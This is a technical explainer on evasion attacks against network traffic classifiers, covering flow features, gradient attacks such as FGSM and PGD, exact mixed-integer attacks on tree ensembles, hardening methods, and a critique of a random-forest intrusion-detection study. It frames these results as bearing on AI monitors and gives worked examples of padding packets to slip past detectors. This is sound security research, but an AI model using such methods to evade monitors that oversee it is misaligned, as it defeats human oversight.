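# Evading traffic classifiers: decision trees, neural networks and what the results mean for AI monitors

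## How traffic classifiers work and what an evasion attack is

A traffic classifier is a learned model that sorts network connections by type, using data such as the size, timing and direction of their packets. Network operators use these models to prioritize video calls over file downloads, plan capacity and detect attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained classifier, but not the classifier itself, so that it labels harmful traffic as harmless. For example, someone guessing passwords on a server might pad each packet with meaningless bytes until the connection resembles web browsing.

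Researchers have mostly tested evasion attacks on ensembles of decision trees and on neural networks, and their results conflict. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested several intrusion detectors on heavily altered versions of known attacks. A random forest (an ensemble of trees) still caught 99.8% of the altered connections, while a small convolutional neural network caught 18.7%. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports the reverse. A tiny change cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while a convolutional network was still 95.5% accurate. If trees do resist evasion better on network traffic, should developers build AI monitors differently?

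An AI monitor is a classifier that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states for harm or misuse. It might score each message a user sends to a chatbot, or each command an AI agent is about to run, and raise an alarm when the score is high. This is much like intrusion detection, since harmful cases are rare, false alarms are a burden, and an attacker may keep rewriting the input until it passes. But an AI monitor's input is usually text or a language model's internal numbers, while a traffic classifier's is often a table of packet statistics, so it is far from clear that findings about decision trees apply to AI monitors.

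### From packets to features

Networks carry data in packets, and most traffic classifiers work on groups of related packets called flows. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point within some period and share certain properties, usually the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A flow is roughly one connection between two machines. The software that assembles flows closes a flow's record when the connection ends, when no packet has arrived for a while (typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network), or when the flow reaches a maximum age of perhaps 5 to 30 minutes. One long session can therefore appear in the data as several flows.

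Classifiers work from flows because encryption has hidden most of what is inside the packets. Operators once identified traffic by port number, and later by searching packet contents for known patterns. Applications now share ports and encrypt their contents, but an observer can still measure how big the packets are and when they pass. Pekár and colleagues sort the resulting features into four groups:

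- **Size.** Bulk transfers and video fill packets close to the network's maximum, while a remote login session sends small ones as somebody types.
- **Timing.** The gaps between packets distinguish steady streaming from bursts of human activity, though congestion on the network disturbs them.
- **Volume.** Total packets, total bytes, duration, and rates such as packets per second.
- **Protocol context.** The transport protocol, and the flags that open and close a connection.

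All of these features can be split by direction. CICFlowMeter, which was used to create the popular intrusion-detection dataset CIC-IDS2017, treats the direction of a flow's first packet as forward and the direction of the replies as backward. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), it computes more than 80 statistics per flow. The feature list in *rCamInspector* (2025), a study of hidden-camera detection, has separate entries for the mean size of forward packets, of backward packets and of both together. The separation matters a great deal for evasion because an attacker who opens a connection controls what its own machine sends and when, but has much less control over what the victim's server sends back.

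Some classifiers take the sequence of packets as input instead of summary statistics. *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023) represents a flow as a list of packet sizes, positive from client to server and negative from server to client, and a list of delays. The sizes in a short exchange might be +536, −80, +536, −80. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) distinguishes this kind of input from two others that neural networks use: the raw bytes of a single packet and the raw bytes of a flow's first few packets.

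Whatever features a classifier uses, they are computed from the packets the attacker sends. In a feature-space attack, an experimenter skips the packets and edits the feature table directly. This can produce impossible traffic, such as a flow whose mean packet size rises while its packet count and total bytes stay the same. In a packet-level attack, the experimenter changes the packets into others that a machine can send, and the meter recomputes all the features. The changes must satisfy constraints such as delivering the original data intact and in order.

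### From features to an alarm

A decision tree is a hierarchy of if/else tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, such as "mean forward packet size under 580 bytes", and sends the flow left or right. The flow ends at a leaf, which gives its class. Training determines which features to test, in what order, and at what thresholds.

A single tree tends to fit quirks of its training data, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random resample of the data and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. The forest takes a vote or an average of their outputs. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In a boosted ensemble such as *XGBoost* (2016), every leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from the leaves that the flow reaches. The sigmoid function,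 σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains. If three trees return 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, the sum is 1.7 and the probability of an attack is about 0.85.

A neural network computes its score through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. This works only because the output responds smoothly, or nearly so, to small changes, a property that also helps an attacker. A convolutional network slides small filters along its input to detect local patterns.

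Pekár and colleagues recommend forests and boosted trees for most practical traffic classification. Neural networks have had limited use, partly because they do less well on tabular data such as flow statistics.

All of these models can output a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless flows. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless flows that the detector flags, and it needs to be small because attacks are rare. Pekár and colleagues report that datasets commonly have 100 or even 1,000 harmless samples for each malicious one. At 1,000 to one, a network with a million harmless flows a day would have a thousand malicious flows, and a false-positive rate of 1% would add ten thousand false alarms.

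Because attacks are rare, accuracy is also a poor measure. If 99 flows in 100 are harmless, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. It is better to report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that it flags only the share of harmless flows the operator can tolerate, then counts how many attacks still score above it. Zaro sets each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of a held-back set of harmless flows stay below, so all the models are compared at a 1% false-positive rate. Measures that average over every possible threshold include many thresholds that no operator would use.

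### The smallest change that alters the label

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the evasion problem in one line:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here x is the original input, c(x) is the classifier's label for it, x′ is the altered input, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The smallest successful change is larger for classifiers that are harder to evade.

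The distance d is a proxy for how hard a change is for the attacker to make. Suppose the attacker alters three features by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The L0 distance counts the altered features and gives 3. The L1 distance adds up the changes and gives 0.6. The L-infinity distance takes only the largest change, 0.3, so an attacker with an L-infinity limit can change every feature at once as long as no single change exceeds the limit. Most of the traffic experiments use L-infinity. Experimenters also usually fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and look for any x′ within ε of x that changes the label, rather than for the smallest change that does so. Finding one shows that the classifier is evadable at that budget, but a failed search may only mean that the search method was poor. To certify an input is to prove that no change within the budget works. Computing the exact size of the smallest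 successful change shows whether the input can be certified. A lower bound on that size takes less computation and also certifies the input if the bound exceeds the budget.

How much change a budget of ε allows depends on how the features are scaled. Experimenters rescale features before measuring distance, because byte counts run into the millions and the gaps between packets can be microseconds. In Zaro's scaling, which is logarithmic, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets it grow about fivefold. On a feature scaled to the range 0 to 1, the same 0.2 would be a fifth of the whole range. The idea of a budget comes from image recognition, where an altered picture of a panda should still look like a panda. Traffic doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, and Liu and colleagues set no upper limit. As long as the data arrives and both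 ends can read it, the disguise only adds some bandwidth and delay.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's output. Take a model that computes a weighted sum of n features, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every feature by ε, each in whichever direction lowers the sum, lowers it by ε·m·n. With 40 features and an average weight of 0.5, shifting each feature by only 0.2 lowers the sum by 4. This could take a flow's sum from 3.2 to −0.8, and its probability from 0.96 to 0.31. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

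To find the right direction for each feature, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input feature grows. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the data to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in a single step that moves every feature by the full budget:

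x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the true label and ∇ₓJ the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the budget.

PGD is the usual benchmark attack because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from neural networks that classify images, and it does not cover attacks that work without gradients, which are the main concern for decision trees.

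### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the list of features and the model's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the score or just the verdict. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the classifier belongs to an internet censor, and the attacker sends connections across the censor's gateway and notes which ones get through. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) adds a gray-box case, in which the attacker perhaps knows part of the feature list or the type of model, but not the trained settings.

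An attacker can use black-box access in two ways. One is to keep altering an input and resubmitting it until it passes. The other is to train a surrogate model, find inputs that fool it, and send those to the real target. This second method is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained surrogates with only 800 queries each and got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96% and 89% of the altered inputs, respectively.

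In the same paper, a decision tree misclassified 87% of the handwritten digits that the experimenters had altered to fool a logistic regression, a model with no tests or branches. Across all the models used to craft the altered images, the tree's error rate ranged from 47% to 89%, and a neural network's from about 1% to 38%. Classifying digits with a single tree is very different from classifying traffic flows with a forest, but the result shows that lacking a useful gradient does not by itself make a tree safe.

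### Padding a flow past two detectors

A classifier's gradient can be a poor guide to how hard the classifier is to evade. In an example with invented numbers, a one-split tree flags every flow in which the client's packets have a mean size s under 580 bytes. An attack flow has s = 536. If the attacker adds 44 bytes of padding to every packet, s rises to 580 and the tree no longer flags the flow.

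A single logistic unit, about the smallest possible neural network, can replace the tree. Its score is σ((600 − s)/20), and it raises the alarm at 0.5 or above. The attack flow scores σ(3.2), or 0.96. The score falls to 0.5 when s reaches 600, so the padding must exceed 64 bytes to avoid the alarm.

By the measure of smallest successful change, then, the tree is the easier of the two to evade. A gradient attack gives the opposite impression. At s = 536 each extra byte lowers the unit's score by about 0.002, and that small slope is all an attacker needs to learn that bigger packets help. FGSM with a budget of 70 bytes moves the flow to s = 606, where it scores 0.43 and escapes. (For a logistic model FGSM is exact, as Goodfellow and colleagues note: no other change within the budget does more damage.)

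The tree outputs "attack" at 535, 536 and 537 bytes, so its gradient there is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the flow unchanged. An experimenter who stopped there would record the tree as perfectly robust to 70 bytes of padding, although 44 bytes are enough to evade it.

Larger ensembles behave the same way. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes them as step functions, constant within regions that can be large, so its attack jumps from region to region. *Soft Learning* (2026) states a theorem of "partial adversarial immunity" for systems in which such models hold most of the weight, but the theorem covers only white-box attacks that use gradients.

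An attacker without a gradient can still evade the tree by trial and error. Trying 550, 565 and 580 bytes in turn succeeds on the third attempt. The attacker can also reuse a flow that fools another model, since the 606-byte flow that fools the logistic unit also exceeds the tree's threshold. The reverse doesn't work, because the 580-byte flow that barely passes the tree still scores 0.73 on the logistic unit. So when a paper reports an FGSM result for a random forest, the gradient must have come from a source other than the forest itself, and the result depends partly on that source.

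The amount of padding the attacker needs depends on the alarm threshold and on how the feature is defined. If the operator lowers the unit's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the attacker needs about 92 bytes instead of 64, but the operator gets more false alarms. If s were the mean over both directions, and the server sent as many packets as the client, the attacker would have to add 88 bytes to each of its own packets to raise the mean by 44.

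Now suppose the tree splits first on the size of the server's replies. If the server's packets average under 100 bytes, as they might when it keeps refusing wrong passwords, the tree flags the flow at once. Otherwise it tests s. The attack flow draws 80-byte replies, so the tree flags it whether the attacker pads its packets by 44, 64 or 500 bytes, because the path to that leaf never tests the size of the client's packets. To evade this tree, the attacker would have to find requests that draw longer replies.

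Giving the logistic unit the same information does not protect it as well. If short replies add 5 to the sum inside the sigmoid, the score becomes σ((600 − s)/20 + 5), and the attacker now needs more than 164 bytes of padding. This is a lot, but still possible, because one term in a sum can always offset another. A network with more layers could represent the tree's veto, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Forests and boosted trees fall in between because they add or average the outputs of many trees, so trees that never test the reply can outvote those that do. Zaro suggests that the tree ensembles in that experiment may have held up so well because they split on features the attacker could not change, but did not test this.

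## An exact attack on tree ensembles: digit recognition, 2016

The claim that tree ensembles are easy to evade goes back to Kantchelian and colleagues, who attacked classifiers of handwritten digits. Most attacks at the time followed a gradient, which doesn't work against trees. Kantchelian and colleagues instead computed the smallest change to an image that would alter an ensemble's label, and found that it was tiny. Boosted trees and random forests were among the most accurate of the seven models they compared, and the easiest to evade. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) still cites the result as showing that both kinds of ensemble are "highly vulnerable".

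### Why the smallest change is hard to find

For a single tree, the smallest change is easy to find. Each leaf corresponds to a box, a range of allowed values for each feature. The attacker measures the distance to every box with the other label and picks the nearest. In an ensemble, the same altered input goes through all the trees, so the attacker needs a combination of leaves, one per tree, whose boxes all overlap. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each have 16^1000 combinations, though most are impossible.

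Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause at once. The proof turns a puzzle into an ensemble with one small tree per clause, which returns 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ensemble adds up these outputs and labels an input positive only if the sum equals the number of clauses. The search starts from the input in which every variable is false. If that input is labeled positive, it solves the puzzle. Otherwise, any altered input with a positive label solves it, and if none exists, the puzzle has no solution.

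Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can quickly find the smallest change for every possible ensemble. This is a worst-case result. Some ensembles encode very hard puzzles, but the ones people actually train may not.

### The attack as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is the problem of minimizing a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have used such programs for decades to plan routes and schedules, and good commercial solvers exist. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the evasion problem in this form and ran it through one of these solvers, Gurobi.

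They illustrate the translation with a single tree whose leaves return −2, 1, 1 and 2. Suppose the tree uses two features, a and b, as follows (the tests and the input are invented):

- If a < 5 and b < 3, it returns −2.
- If a < 5 and b ≥ 3, it returns 1.
- If 5 ≤ a < 8, it returns 1.
- If a ≥ 8, it returns 2.

The label is negative when the total is below 0. An input with a = 4 and b = 1 scores −2, and the attacker wants a positive label.

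Each test gets a **predicate variable**, which is 1 if the test is true of the altered input and 0 otherwise. Here p₁ stands for a < 5, p₂ for b < 3, and p₃ for a < 8. A test that occurs in several trees has only one variable.

**Predicate consistency.** A number below 5 is also below 8, so p₁ can't be 1 while p₃ is 0. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₃ enforces this. A feature with many thresholds needs a chain of such inequalities, in the order of the thresholds.

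**Leaf variables and leaf consistency.** Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, so l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1. It can reach a leaf only if every test on the path has the result that leads there. This requires l₁ ≤ p₁ and l₁ ≤ p₂ for the first leaf, and l₂ ≤ p₁ and l₂ ≤ 1 − p₂ for the second.

**Mislabel constraint.** The active leaves must add up to the other label: −2l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

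The tree's output depends only on which interval each feature falls in, so the objective needs only the smallest change that moves each feature into each interval. Under the L1 distance, the change to a is 0 if it stays below 5, 1 if it has to reach 5, and 4 if it has to reach 8. The expression 4 − p₁ − 3p₃ gives these values. For b the change is 2 − 2p₂, so the program minimises 6 − p₁ − 2p₂ − 3p₃. Other distances need different weights, and L-infinity needs one extra variable that is at least as large as the change to any feature.

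The smallest change that evades the classifier raises a to 5, a distance of 1. Now add a second tree that returns 0.5 if a < 5 and −1.5 otherwise. Raising a to 5 gains 3 points in the first tree but loses 2 in the second, for a total of −0.5. The smallest change that works is now to raise b to 3, a distance of 2, for a total of 1.5. With a thousand trees there are many such conflicts, and the solver has to resolve them all together.

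The solver finds the smallest evasion by branch and bound. It first lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. It then picks one variable, solves the problem with that variable fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and keeps splitting. When the lower bound for a branch is no smaller than the distance of the best evasion found so far, the solver drops the branch. Once no branches remain, the best evasion found is provably the smallest, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

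The program is also fairly small. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests and 16 leaves, so a thousand such trees need at most about 31,000 variables. Solving took between a few seconds and 30 minutes, according to an earlier draft of the paper.

### Telling a 2 from a 6

The task was to tell a 2 from a 6 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features scaled from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues trained on 11,876 images and tuned each model on the 1,990 test images, because they wanted the best version of each model rather than a fair estimate of its accuracy. They then attacked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

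The boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees. Besides this and the random forest, there were five models:

- Two logistic regressions. One had an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and the other an L2 penalty, which keeps all the weights small.
- A neural network with three hidden layers.
- A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which scores an image by its similarity to stored training images.
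- A convex polytope machine, which has thirty linear classifiers for each digit and uses the highest score from each group.

They measured the changes by L0, L1, L-infinity and L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade by all four measures. The neural network and the polytope machine did about equally well, and the support vector machine was apparently the hardest to evade. The logistic regression with the L1 penalty was much more brittle than the other logistic regression because it put large weights on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels had a large effect.

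Kantchelian and colleagues published the distances as box plots. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, repeated the exact search on the same task, with the same number and depth of boosted trees, and reported averages. Under L-infinity, the smallest successful change averaged 0.064, or about 16 of the 256 grey levels. Under L1 it averaged 0.721, so the changes to all the pixels added up to less than turning one pixel from black to white. The L2 average was 0.182. A random forest needed an average L-infinity change of 0.121, almost twice the boosted trees' figure. For L0, the earlier draft of the 2016 paper gives a median of 8 pixels out of 784 for boosted trees.

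The trees faced a stronger attack than the neural network did. Gurobi found the true minimum change for the trees, the linear models and the polytope machine, but Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the neural network and the support vector machine with projected gradient descent (and a step-by-step search for L0). These methods give only an upper limit on the smallest change, so a better attack might have found a smaller one. This could make the neural network look stronger than it is compared with the trees, the opposite of the problem with FGSM, which makes trees look stronger than they are. The experiment therefore shows that these trees were brittle, and more brittle than the linear models and the polytope machine, but the gap between the trees and the neural network is less certain.

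### Hardening the ensemble

A natural defence is to train on altered images with their correct labels, but this takes millions of images, and the exact search is far too slow to produce that many. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore devised a faster, approximate attack. It repeatedly changes the pixel that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label, until it reaches a set limit on the number of pixels changed.

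Trying every pixel in turn would mean running the whole ensemble 784 times for each step size. Their shortcut, symbolic prediction, uses the structure of the trees. In a tree of depth 4, an image passes at most four tests on its way to a leaf, so at most four pixels can individually change that tree's output. The algorithm follows the branches that a change to each of these pixels would open, records the effect on the score, and adds up the effects across trees. In the earlier draft, this attack took less than a second per image, while the exact L0 search took up to several hours on the hardened models.

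Adversarial boosting makes the attack part of training. Boosting adds one tree at a time, and before each new tree the algorithm alters all 11,876 training images to fool the current ensemble. It changes at most 28 pixels in each image, which is the length of the picture's diagonal and too few to make a 2 look like a 6. The next tree trains on the original and altered images together, fewer than 24,000 in all, and the algorithm then replaces the altered images with a new set. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble trains on more than 11 million altered images.

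The hardened ensemble needed deeper trees (6 levels instead of 4) but was slightly more accurate than the original. Under L0 it was harder to evade than the support vector machine, the previous best. Kantchelian's thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes it as five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles and two times less than the polytope machine. These figures may overstate its robustness somewhat, because the solver had not finished after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore started it from the approximate attack's solution and took the best evasion it found within an hour, so the true minimum could be smaller.

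However, the ensemble was easier to evade than the original under the other distances, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because boosting never revises a tree once it is added, so the early trees, whose training data included only the early altered images, remain weak points. I doubt this is the whole explanation.

The earlier draft retrained the whole ensemble from scratch 60 times on a growing collection of altered images, so every tree was trained on them. The median L0 change rose from 8 pixels to 30, but robustness under the other three distances still fell. The choice of attack probably matters more, because an ensemble that learns to withstand large changes to a few pixels may come to rely a little on many pixels, which makes it easier to evade by changing all of them slightly.

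### Robust splits and faster proofs

Chen and colleagues changed how the trees choose their splits. Ordinary training considers which side of a threshold each example falls on, but not how close it is. In their illustration, one split classifies eight of ten points correctly, but all ten lie so near the threshold that an attacker can push all of them across. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but that number doesn't drop under attack. Robust training chooses the second split because it scores each candidate by the worst result the attacker could cause within a budget ε. Computing that worst case exactly would take too long, so for boosted trees the algorithm checks four cases: no points move, all the points near the threshold move left, they all move right, or they all swap sides.

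On the digit task this worked under every distance they measured. The smallest change rose from 0.064 to 0.315 under L-infinity, from 0.721 to 1.843 under L1, and from 0.182 to 0.781 under L2. The gains were mostly smaller on other data. The table gives Chen and colleagues' exact L-infinity results for boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Features | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
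|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 vs 6 | 784 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| cod-rna | 8 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

Later methods let the defender describe the attacker more precisely. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), the TREANT method accepts rules about what the attacker can do but trains slowly. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, a faster method with a setting that trades accuracy against robustness. In a thesis on the same approach, *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, the defender can set a maximum change or an allowed direction for each feature. This suits traffic,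 where an attacker can easily pad a packet but can't shrink it below the size of the data it has to carry.

Verification also became faster with *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Its algorithm uses the fact that if every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all of them share a common region. It merges the trees in small groups, keeps only the combinations of leaves that overlap, and makes a pessimistic assumption about how the groups combine, which gives a lower bound on the smallest successful change. On the digit task, it took 0.585 seconds per image, compared with 23 seconds for the exact program, and guaranteed a distance of 0.046 when the true minimum was 0.057. On HIGGS, a large physics dataset, the time fell from 68 minutes to 1.29 seconds.

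### From pixels to packets

In the digit experiment, the attacker could change each of the 784 pixels independently. An attacker on a network has less freedom, because the server controls its own replies and many features depend on one another. These restrictions only remove options, so they can make the smallest successful change larger but never smaller. If an exact search without the restrictions finds no evasion within the budget, real traffic can't evade the ensemble within that budget either. Any evasion the search does find may be impossible to send as real traffic.

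Trees seem to be brittle even on data with fewer features than images. In the table, three of the four datasets with 22 features or fewer had even smaller minimum changes than the digits. But Chen and colleagues did not test neural networks on these datasets, so we can't tell from the results whether trees are the weaker choice for tabular data.

Distances are also harder to interpret for traffic. In an image, a change of 0.064 means the same thing for every pixel. If a traffic dataset scales each feature by its maximum, that change is 96 bytes for a packet size that goes up to 1,500 bytes, and 64 megabytes for a flow volume that goes up to a gigabyte. An L-infinity bound treats these two changes as equal, although they take the attacker very different amounts of effort.

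The exact method is easier to apply to traffic classifiers than the digit results. If the attacker can't change a feature, the experimenter fixes its predicate variables at their original values. To model a different alarm threshold, they replace the 0 in the mislabel constraint. The tree in the earlier example flags every flow with short server replies. With the reply size fixed, the program has no solution, which proves that no amount of padding will evade that tree.

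## A random forest that collapsed: intrusion detection on ACI-IoT-2023

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian, Fiondella and Kul found that a random forest was brittle on network traffic too. It was the most accurate of their three intrusion detectors at first, but became by far the least accurate when they altered the inputs slightly. They call this the "False Champion Problem" and recommend convolutional networks for systems that face attackers. However, the forest's inputs included the date and time of each flow and an arbitrary ID, which may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

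### Three detectors and thirty features

The ACI-IoT-2023 dataset comes from an emulated home network. *ACI-IoT-2023* (Nack, McKenzie and Bastian, 2024) describes five days of recording on physical internet-connected devices, with normal use and staged attacks. The dataset has about 1.23 million flows in 12 classes, one for benign traffic and 11 for kinds of attack such as port scans, floods and password guessing. Only 27% of the flows are benign, whereas nearly all flows on a real network would be.

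Raj and colleagues used 30 features. Twenty-five of these describe a flow's behavior, such as its duration, packet sizes and timing. The other five are the flow ID, source port, destination port, protocol and timestamp. They rescaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation. (They describe this as 1% of the feature's range, but a range normally spans several standard deviations.)

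The "CNN" is an ordinary neural network with six fully connected layers of 256 units each and no convolutions. The second model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which normally reads a sequence and carries a memory from one step to the next. Raj and colleagues gave it all 30 features as a single step, so there was no earlier memory for its forget gate to discard. This weakens their suggestion that the forget gate might filter out an attacker's small changes. The third model is a random forest of 100 or 200 trees.

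The researchers attacked both neural networks with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, using each network's gradient. The random forest has no gradient, so they gave it the inputs they had altered to fool the CNN. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 246,283 test flows.

| Attack | Budget | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.06% | 99.36% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
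| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest lost nearly all its performance at the smallest budget, and larger budgets made no real difference. The two neural networks declined more gradually. The CNN did much better than the LSTM at a budget of 0.01, but slightly worse at 0.05 and 0.1.

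### The case for the neural network

Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way trees split the data. A tiny change can send a flow just below a threshold down the other branch, and its label may then change abruptly. A neural network's output changes smoothly, so they expect an attacker to need larger changes. They recommend the CNN for production, partly because operators can plan for a detector that degrades gradually.

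The choice of attack makes this advice look stronger. The attacker knew the CNN's weights and had never seen the forest, yet the forest did almost 69 percentage points worse than the CNN. An attack designed for the forest could only have found more failures, since each altered flow the forest mislabeled is already proof that the flow can evade it within the budget.

The CNN wasn't very robust either. PGD cut its accuracy to 45.3% at a budget of 0.05, only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because mistaking one kind of scan for another lowers it as much as missing the scan altogether. Raj and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

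Many of the forest's errors may have been missed attacks. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 score of 0.116. (The F1 score combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are correct.) A detector that called every flow benign would score almost the same on this test set, with an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of 0.114. This is only an inference from the totals, and the scores for individual categories don't fit it well. That detector would have an F1 score of about 0.42 on benign traffic and zero on brute-force attacks. According to Raj and colleagues, the forest fell below 0.4 on benign traffic and stayed above 0.4 only on brute-force attacks.

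Raj and colleagues also report CLEVER scores, which they list as a certified robustness metric. The original CLEVER method uses a network's gradients to estimate the smallest change that would alter its label. Their version takes 100 flows from one class and averages the distances between them. This calculation doesn't use a classifier, so the scores can't show that one model is more robust than another. The low scores for scanning attacks mean only that the scans resemble one another, though Raj and colleagues interpret them as a vulnerability in every architecture.

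### Would random noise do the same?

At the smallest FGSM budget, the altered flows fooled the CNN only 4.5% of the time but the forest 73.2% of the time. Transfer attacks normally exploit mistakes that two models share, but here at least 68.7% of the test flows must have fooled the forest without fooling the CNN they were designed against. This suggests that the CNN's gradient mattered little, and that almost any shift of this size might have broken the forest.

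Raj and colleagues also tested the forest on random noise, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 to every feature. If this breaks the forest too, then the forest can't tolerate small disturbances of any kind, and the collapse isn't specific to adversarial attacks. At the lowest setting, the noise changes each feature by about 0.008 on average, slightly less than FGSM does at a budget of 0.01.

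The paper gives no accuracy figures for the noise test. Its table of recommendations marks the forest as unsuitable under "distribution shift" and the CNN as the best choice, which suggests that the forest did badly. But that heading also covers a separate test that made rare attacks ten times more common, so the table doesn't show how much damage the noise did.

### A hundredth of a standard deviation

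A tiny shift can have a large effect on the identifier features. Raj and colleagues used label encoding, which assigns a whole number to each distinct flow ID. Flow IDs are usually strings containing the two machines' addresses, their ports and the protocol. If the encoder numbers them in alphabetical order, as the standard tool does, neighboring numbers tend to belong to the same machines. The forest could then detect the attacker's machine from the flow ID, even though addresses are not among the listed features.

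The estimates below are inferences that assume each feature's values are spread evenly. The standard deviation is then the range divided by √12, or about 29% of the range, so a budget of 0.01 standard deviations is about 0.29% of the range.

- **Flow ID.** If nearly all 1.23 million IDs are distinct, the code moves by about 3,500. That takes it past thousands of places where a tree could have put a threshold.
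- **Ports.** Port numbers go up to 65,535, so a port moves by about 190. Port 22, which is for remote logins, becomes port 212 or an impossible −168.
- **Timestamp.** Over five days of recording, the time moves by about 21 minutes.

Suppose a tree has learned that flows with codes from 600,000 to 602,000 are password guessing. A shift of 3,500 moves all of them out of that range. Likewise, a 21-minute shift moves every flow out of a 15-minute attack window. But if a port scan fills a block of 400,000 consecutive codes, a shift of 3,500 moves fewer than 1% of its flows out of the block. The shift in flow IDs alone therefore can't explain the whole collapse unless the trees cut the codes into narrow ranges.

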